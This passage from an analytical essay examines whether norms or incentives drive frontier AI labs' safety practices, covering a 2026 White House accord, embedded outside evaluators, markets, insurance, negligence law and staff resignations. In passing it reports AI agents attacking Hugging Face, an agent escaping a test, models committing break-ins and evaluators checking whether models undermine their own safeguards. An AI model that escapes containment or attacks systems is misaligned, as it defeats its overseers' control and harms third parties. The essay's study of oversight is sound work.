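The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures, with only a vague mention of future laws. Amodei signed it but called it just "a start".

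In form, this agreement resembles an attempt to create a norm. Each signatory saw the others publicly accept the same rules, which could strengthen both expectations in Bicchieri's definition. But refusing would also have been risky so soon after the events of June, and signatories could expect signing to delay stricter legislation. We can't tell from the signatures alone which of these factors mattered.

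The administration then added some pressure. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on dates with the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The board review has the loosest wording. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

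Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

### How outside review developed

The order of events is clearest for outside review of developers. The table shows each step beside the rules or demands that existed at the time.

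| Date | Step | Rules or demands at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR reviews a trial version of an Anthropic risk report | EU Code |
| February–March 2026 | METR studies risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | EU Code; SB 53 |
| September 12 | Anthropic promises evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman promises the same at OpenAI | Illinois has passed its audit law |
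| September 29 | Six companies sign the accord | The accord itself |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces METR's new access | Accord, with no deadline |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces four outside assessors | Accord, with no deadline |
| December 3 | The six companies agree to hire auditors by December 31 | Accord, with a deadline |

The accord can't have caused the early steps. SB 53 can't explain them well either, since it makes developers disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The European Code does call for outside testing of the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

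But several early reviews went beyond testing a model. For the 2025 trial, METR read internal documents and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Meta took part although it had refused to sign the Code. Anthropic was also running trials of outside review in February, before its own policy required any. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report and listed how the original review differed from an updated version.

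A norm among professionals explains these trials well. Staff at METR and the developers know each other, and many of them think that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety. But companies gave up little by taking part and could gain some credit for it, so the trials are weaker evidence for norms than Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Defense Department.

### Why the access deepened in September

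Anthropic took a bigger step by promising evaluators free access throughout the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made this commitment unilaterally and called on governments to make other developers match it. He argued for slowing AI development more generally because AI was increasingly speeding up its own improvement and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted every developer to act as if that attack had happened to it. He argued that embedded evaluators would make it possible to check whether companies were keeping their promises to slow down.

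The attack also changed evaluators' ideas about testing, but not anyone's norms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. People who already believed in outside review now had a reason to want a different kind.

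Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead may well gain from a slowdown that binds everyone. This explains Amodei's call for industry-wide limits better than it explains his promise on evaluators, which Anthropic made whether or not its rivals followed. But the promise could also reassure investors when several companies had lost control of their agents.

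The supply of evaluators had changed too. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued no well-established organizations existed to carry out broader reviews. People at METR had thought the companies' reluctance to share information was the bigger obstacle. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so a shortage of evaluators had become a weaker excuse. Some of the companies' apparent new willingness in September to let evaluators in may just reflect that there were now evaluators available to do the work.

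### The same promise, two kinds of access

Altman and Amodei made their promises on the same day, but their companies carried them out very differently. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk staff. Anthropic can't block the researchers' reports. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

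OpenAI chose four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in detail:

- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
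- Transluce takes no payment, can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Apollo Research has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards. But it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

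In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the accord and the promise.

The accord calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, a much lower standard than employee-like access. It may have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep and so lowered the company's standards, though it was meant to raise them across the industry. That would fit the incentive hypothesis, which predicts that a developer will do only enough to satisfy the people it has to satisfy. There are also innocent explanations. OpenAI had been dealing with security failures for months, and giving outsiders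 wide access creates another way for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it thinks no sensitive information was taken. Transluce also expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. If that happens on something like Anthropic's terms, the November arrangement will look like a cautious start.

Norms don't fully explain Anthropic's choices either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. These ties probably helped the practice spread, but they also make it a weaker check. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take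 back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Illinois's audits won't have that weakness, because from 2028 a developer that dismisses its auditor will have to hire another.

Anthropic and OpenAI had outsiders at work before the White House set its December deadline, so the deadline will be a poor test of their motives. Google and Meta had at least taken part in METR's study in February. Nvidia and SpaceX will be a better test, since neither took part in that study or, as far as the public record shows, had made a comparable arrangement by early December. If they hire auditors in the last days of December and give them little access, government pressure will be the obvious explanation. It would be a weaker explanation if they gave auditors broad access and a right to publish, because those terms aren't in the accord.

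## Whether customers, investors, insurers and courts reward safety

Customers can reward safety by buying safer products, investors by paying more for shares in careful companies, and insurers by charging those companies less. Courts can make careless companies pay for the harm they cause. If these incentives explain safety practices, safer companies should have done better financially, or executives should at least have had good reason to expect that they would.

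### Customers

In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign, but gained no advantage over its competitors. Three years later Volvo made a better belt standard in its cars, and went on to become one of the most recognized names in the industry. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) uses Volvo's success to argue that safety can be a selling point. But a seat belt protects the buyer, while most safeguards in a safety framework protect other people. A company that wants a chatbot to answer complaints gains very little from the chatbot's refusal to help with a biological weapon.

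Recent evidence about business customers fits this distinction. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees studied documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

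IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The Chinese models Airbnb uses come from Alibaba, which has no published safety framework and scored 0.87 out of 4.3 on the Future of Life Institute's index.

These customers may still care about safety when a lack of it would hurt them. Airbnb, for example, runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which makes it much less likely that its users' data will end up in China. Customers have less reason to care about misuse that harms others. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean financial institutions in the fall of 2026, but the attack did not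 hurt companies that use DeepSeek for tasks like sorting mail.

The committees wanted to warn against Chinese models and picked companies that used them, so we can't use their report to estimate what share of customers ignores safety. Spending figures don't measure that share either. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of these models doesn't appear in the developers' sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on access to language models at 55%, nearly twice OpenAI's, but its share of actual use must be smaller. Anthropic's customers may be paying for safety, or just for a model that programs well.

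A better measurement would come from offering customers the same model with and without a safeguard, at different prices. A tax credit proposed by Arbel could provide something close to that. He wants the government to give businesses a credit of perhaps 10% for buying certified safe AI, because the market may not fully reward properties such as resistance to misuse. If most customers switched for 10%, that would show that they don't much mind which model they use, and that a fairly small incentive could change what developers build.

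The Defense Department, a very large customer, has made restraint more expensive by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing two military uses of Claude. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that other customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra contract protections, because of the dispute.

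### Revenue and share prices

Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than OpenAI and earns more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and reached $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. The other figures below come from EconoTimes and Liu's report on OpenAI's August pause.

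| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety index score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Share sale | Raised $119.5 billion in November | Still considering one |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion | Seeking $1.25 trillion from private investors |

In the third quarter, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training, and another agent escaped from a test. Yet OpenAI's growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to about 49% in the third, roughly the same as Anthropic's. If a reputation for safety were driving sales, Anthropic should have pulled further ahead.

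Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed mainly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, customers were responding to product quality, which could also explain much of Anthropic's earlier success.

It is hard to tell from the third quarter whether customers punish developers for accidents, because Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models in July, and business customers may take months to switch. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes. Customers may have been reacting late to its accidents, or they may have preferred a rival's newer model.

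Safety could also raise revenue indirectly. If talented engineers join Anthropic because of its principles and then build better models, its reputation for safety contributes to its sales even if no customer cares about safety. Revenue could also increase safety, since a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can afford more safety work. Revenue figures for two companies aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

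Share prices respond faster than customers do. Anthropic's shares, which it sold at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), began trading on November 19. On November 30 the company postponed training its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models. The next day its shares traded above $110, up from roughly $82 a week earlier.

The rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't show that investors reward pauses. A stock index of very large companies was adding Anthropic at about the same time, which leads funds that track the index to buy its shares, and some of the rise may have come before the announcement. But investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster, so executives who feared that a pause would ruin the share price have some reason to fear it less.

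Anthropic's investors also accepted very little control over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to shareholders. This makes it harder to argue that investors will force every frontier developer to maximize profit. Investors can still refuse to provide more money, and Anthropic may need it. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

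Anthropic's filing for investors may show what it thinks they want. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit earnings from its most capable models.

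The filing discusses danger at length, and Nolan notes that it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it treats these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He keeps a register of harms that AI has caused to other people, and says the filing doesn't mention one of them, workers losing their skills by relying on AI. An investor who cares only about returns has no reason to want such a harm reduced unless it will eventually cost the company money.

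### Event studies of accidents

Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to news. They estimate how much a company's share price would normally have changed, given the rest of the market, and subtract this from the actual change to get the abnormal return. If the market rises 1% on the day of an accident and the company's shares, which normally rise and fall by the same percentage as the market, fall 3%, the abnormal return is −4%. The sum of the abnormal returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

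*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applied this method to five American companies that had AI incidents. Their average cumulative abnormal return was −21.04%, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. If the first figure is right, investors punish AI failures severely.

However, with only five companies, one very large loss can account for most of the average. Four losses of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%. The companies with incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so some of them may have been in trouble for other reasons. They were also banks and financial firms, so the result is weak evidence of how investors would treat a company that develops frontier models.

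Spillovers between competitors can also distort estimates of how much an accident lowers a developer's share price, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) illustrates with the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Suppose an accident lowers one developer's shares by 4%, and a researcher uses a rival's shares to estimate what would have happened without the accident. If the rival gains 2% because investors expect customers to switch, the researcher will estimate a loss of 6%. If the accident frightens investors about the whole industry and the rival loses 3%, the researcher will estimate a loss of 1%.

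Evidence on how investors react to more capable models is better. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked companies by how sensitive their shares were to AI developments. In the days after Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI released a major model, the most sensitive shares beat the least sensitive by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The adjusted result is only weakly significant, and it concerns companies exposed to AI in general. It suggests investors welcome progress in AI, but doesn't show how much they would mind a delay for safety.

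Researchers have hardly been able to do a good study of how investors react to frontier developers' accidents, because OpenAI is still private, Anthropic was private until November, and Google and Meta are so large that an AI accident may barely affect their share prices. However, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identified 9,001 AI incidents between 2016 and September 2026 and distinguished the organizations that provided each system from those that used it. Researchers could use the same distinction in an event study to find out whether investors blame the developer or its customer.

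The lack of good measurements makes the incentive hypothesis much harder to test, because someone can always say that a company paused because it expected a reward or didn't pause because it expected a loss. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since executives act on what they expect investors to do.

### Insurers

An insurer could reward safety by charging careful developers lower premiums. It would do so if their safeguards reduced its expected payouts, but those payouts may cover only a tiny part of the harm.

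Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion in damage, and a developer has insurance for the first $500 million. A new safeguard reduces the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. That prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, but reduces the insurer's expected payouts by only $500,000. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, its benefit to society far exceeds its cost, but a premium discount equal to the insurer's savings would cover only a tenth of that cost.

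According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that a catastrophe could cost more than any one insurer, and perhaps all insurers together, could cover. The warning is credible, even though companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of before selling shares.

Some insurers may not cover AI harm at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An exclusion removes the insurer's interest in safety, but it also leaves the policyholder to pay for an accident. Businesses that lose their cover might therefore care more about safety than they did when insured, and demand safer models or ask the developer to promise compensation.

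To know whether insurers influence developers, we would need to compare premiums before and after a developer improved its safeguards. Insurance contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't easily do this. Until someone publishes those premiums, insurance is a plausible incentive for safety, but we can't cite it as evidence that incentives explain what developers have done so far.

### Courts

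A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If a month of extra testing costs $50 million and would reduce the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of $200 million. A developer that skips it is negligent.

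Nobody can calculate *P* this precisely for a frontier model, so courts also look at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains how this can give a voluntary commitment legal force. Several companies adopt a practice to deal with a known danger, experts generally agree that it is a good one, and it becomes common, though not necessarily universal. A lawyer can then ask why the defendant didn't follow it. Negligence law can therefore give managers an incentive to follow a professional norm even if they never accepted it.

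Developers have published twelve safety frameworks, so a lawyer could argue that a reasonable frontier developer has one. It would be harder to argue that a reasonable developer tests its models in a particular way, because the frameworks differ much more on testing. A victim suing a developer would also have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm.

A developer that follows industry practice can still be held liable for negligence. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Tug companies had no general custom of carrying radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Developers that all dropped a cheap and effective test could therefore still be negligent, but it would be much harder to prove that reasonable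 care required the test once nobody was using it.

Courts may also discourage candor. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic has warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company that has described a danger in detail can hardly claim later that it couldn't have foreseen it. If the company has published an ambitious standard, a victim's lawyer can also measure its conduct against that standard. So fear of lawsuits could make a developer more careful but also make its safety framework vaguer. Publishing nothing only partly protects a developer, because a court can still judge it by what its competitors do.

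The best-known lawsuits over chatbots allege harm to their users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. That August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but the terrible publicity it brought might have been enough by itself.

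Neither case tests whether following a safety framework counts as reasonable care against the dangers that frameworks cover. The families knew which chatbot the boys had used and had records of the conversations, but victims of a biological attack might never learn which model had helped the attacker, or whether he could have carried out the attack without it. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains parental controls much better than it explains safeguards against biological weapons.

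## What staff and the wider profession say and do

If norms explain developers' safety practices, AI researchers should have favored those practices before companies adopted them. Staff who feel strongly about the practices should also be willing to give something up to defend them.

### Surveys of researchers

In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, support for safety research grew before any developer had a safety framework. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, a year before the first framework. The typical respondent in 2022 put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei joined hundreds of scientists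 and other experts in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, Time reported.

Researchers can want more safety research without wanting to hold back a product. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those invited. Asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current speed and 38% chose faster. So the profession had no shared belief in restraint when companies were writing the first frameworks.

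The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%. One respondent, Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasized "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 3% figure also understates concern about the dangers that safety frameworks cover. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use, which was the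 most common answer.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in June and July 2024, inviting 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analyzed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. Because 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organizations, few could have influenced a frontier developer's decision to release a model.

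Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar view among 272 experts, who assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the majority. Neither study shows what researchers think a responsible developer must do.

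People who worry about AI can also want it developed quickly. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). As a group, they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure in 2023 was 35%, but the questions were different, so the size of any shift is unclear. The survey appeared in November, months after OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, so it is poor evidence that opinion changed before practice did. The summer's accidents probably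 affected both opinion and practice.

None of these surveys measures a norm in Bicchieri's sense. That would require asking the people who decide on releases whether they would delay one, whether they think their counterparts elsewhere would, and whether they think those counterparts expect them to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has designed an anonymous survey of staff at six developers about what stops them from raising concerns. AIWI promises not to compare companies, which may encourage people to answer but means the results won't show whether norms differ between employers.

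### A letter from inside the companies

The closest thing to a poll of frontier developers' staff is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now, although some headlines suggested it did, and it asks nothing of the signers' employers. It says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

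Mowshowitz quotes a count of signatures on the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades.

| Developer | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed | Safety index (0 to 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2.01 |

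The companies rank in the same order on both measures, as we would expect if staff norms affect practice. Mowshowitz also notes that xAI, which scored only 0.65 on the index, is conspicuously absent. But signing was easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. People who want restraint may also choose to work at Anthropic because of its practices, in which case the practices explain the signatures.

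Signers risked little, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within a day. Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous in a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymous signers get no public credit, so their signatures are slightly better evidence of sincerity. The anonymous signatures also suggest that some staff still saw a risk in speaking openly.

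Staff seem to have become bolder since June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI's dangers. None of OpenAI's current employees signed that letter by name, but the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed another letter in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2024 letter criticized the companies, while the 2026 letter asked for something their leaders also wanted.

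The 2026 letter probably didn't cause OpenAI's August slowdown, because Mowshowitz reported just a day after its publication that Altman had described a partial halt. The letter's effect on politicians is clearer. A week later, US congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support for the letter in *STATEMENT* (2026) and called for mandatory rules. If passed, such rules would bind even executives who don't agree with their staff.

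### How scarce staff can make a breach expensive

Staff can also put pressure on their employer directly. For this to work, four things have to happen:

1. Enough staff think it would be wrong to drop a safeguard, and each expects others to object too.
2. They find out that the company plans to drop it.
3. They can easily find other jobs, while the company can't easily replace them.
4. Executives foresee that they might leave, and count this as a cost of dropping the safeguard.

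Suppose that in the two-company game above, fines and the danger to the company itself give it a *g* of 1.5, which is too low for it to keep its safeguards. Suppose also that losing a key engineer lowers the company's payoff by 0.3, and that executives expect four to leave in protest if it drops its safeguards. This raises *g* to 1.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.7, so the company keeps its safeguards if it is more than 30% confident that its rival will too, even though the executives' own beliefs about right and wrong haven't changed.

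Staff don't always use this power for safety. OpenAI's board was supposed to keep the company to its mission, but when it dismissed Altman, staff helped to reverse the decision in what Fortune (2025) calls a "mass employee revolt". Many of them owned shares that they hoped to sell soon.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left six months later, but their departures didn't save their alignment team. Staff fared better in a dispute over the terms for leaving. The Information describes an OpenAI policy, exposed in May 2024, that required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI removed the policy after the public outcry.

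Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence of conviction, because he expected to lose a great deal by it. The policy also affected those who stayed. If people who leave can't say why, their colleagues may not learn that a safeguard is in danger, and executives have less to fear from a resignation.

### Resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

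The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Jerusalem Post article *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes a similar estimate from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes other current staff who spoke up after Coxon's announcement, which received 24 million views within two days.

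On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Worry about losing more staff may have contributed, but the companies had other reasons, and executives had probably been considering such a large change for longer than four days.

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his essay in The Atlantic, in which he blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. He said the company rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care, and he wanted rigor like that of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

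Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. If he is right, OpenAI's staff may sincerely follow a safety norm that suits less capable systems, and more commitment to it wouldn't help much.

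### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI's first explanation was that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company didn't say what the information was.

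*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers responded in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

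Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule because they thought evaluators needed the information. Almost any company would punish a serious leak, so we would need to know what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI has been more lenient with people who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

The effect on their colleagues depends less on who is right. The three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may decide to tell METR as little as possible, even if OpenAI never intended that. The dismissals also show that scarce expertise gives staff only limited leverage, since OpenAI judged that it could do without three specialists when it badly needed safety expertise.

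### What happens to those who remain

A threat to resign works only until people carry it out. In the example above, the four engineers can't threaten to leave over the next safeguard once they have left. If their replacements don't share the norm, *g* falls back to 1.5, and the company will drop that safeguard too.

Departures can also silence people who still hold the norm. Imagine ten researchers. One would object to a dangerous release even if nobody else did, another only if at least one colleague had objected, a third only if two had, and so on. All ten end up objecting. If the one who would object alone resigns, nobody else starts, although nine people are just as worried as before. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of example in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently.)

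A public resignation may encourage those who stay to speak up, if they count it as an objection. Coxon's seems to have done so in the short run, when Hubinger and others spoke up. A quiet departure, or one covered by a non-disparagement agreement, removes the objector without encouraging anyone else.

High turnover makes a norm harder to maintain. Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Most staff must therefore have learned what OpenAI expects of them fairly recently, from colleagues who were often new themselves.

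Staff who leave can also take their norms to another developer. Leike, for example, left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, a rival. If many people make the same choice, the least careful company becomes even less careful while the most careful one becomes more so. This could make the industry more dangerous, since a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

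In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns that a job can distort judgment, and writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

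Bengio grants that staff have access to far more information and resources than outsiders, which is one reason to stay. Another is the fear of being replaced by someone worse. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says many safety researchers feel trapped because if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

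The prospect of being replaced is a weaker reason for a researcher to stay at a company than it seems. If the company can easily replace her, it has little reason to listen to her, so she gives up little influence by leaving. If she is hard to replace, she has real influence inside, but her departure would also slow the company down, so being hard to replace doesn't favor either choice.

The kind of work an employee does and whether she uses her influence matter more. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable. If Hubinger left, it would lose someone who tries to make them safe, so Bengio's advice seems stronger for people in Coxon's position. It is also stronger for those who stay silent, because they give executives no reason to expect resistance. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues like this, who accept that the race is happening, put their heads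 down and make their own work as safe as possible.

Bengio isn't a neutral adviser, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI and is looking for staff. But organizations like LawZero make it possible for safety researchers to leave a developer and stay in the profession. Benton, a safety researcher, left Anthropic to join METR, where he can use what he knows to check developers from outside.

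### Telling the effects apart

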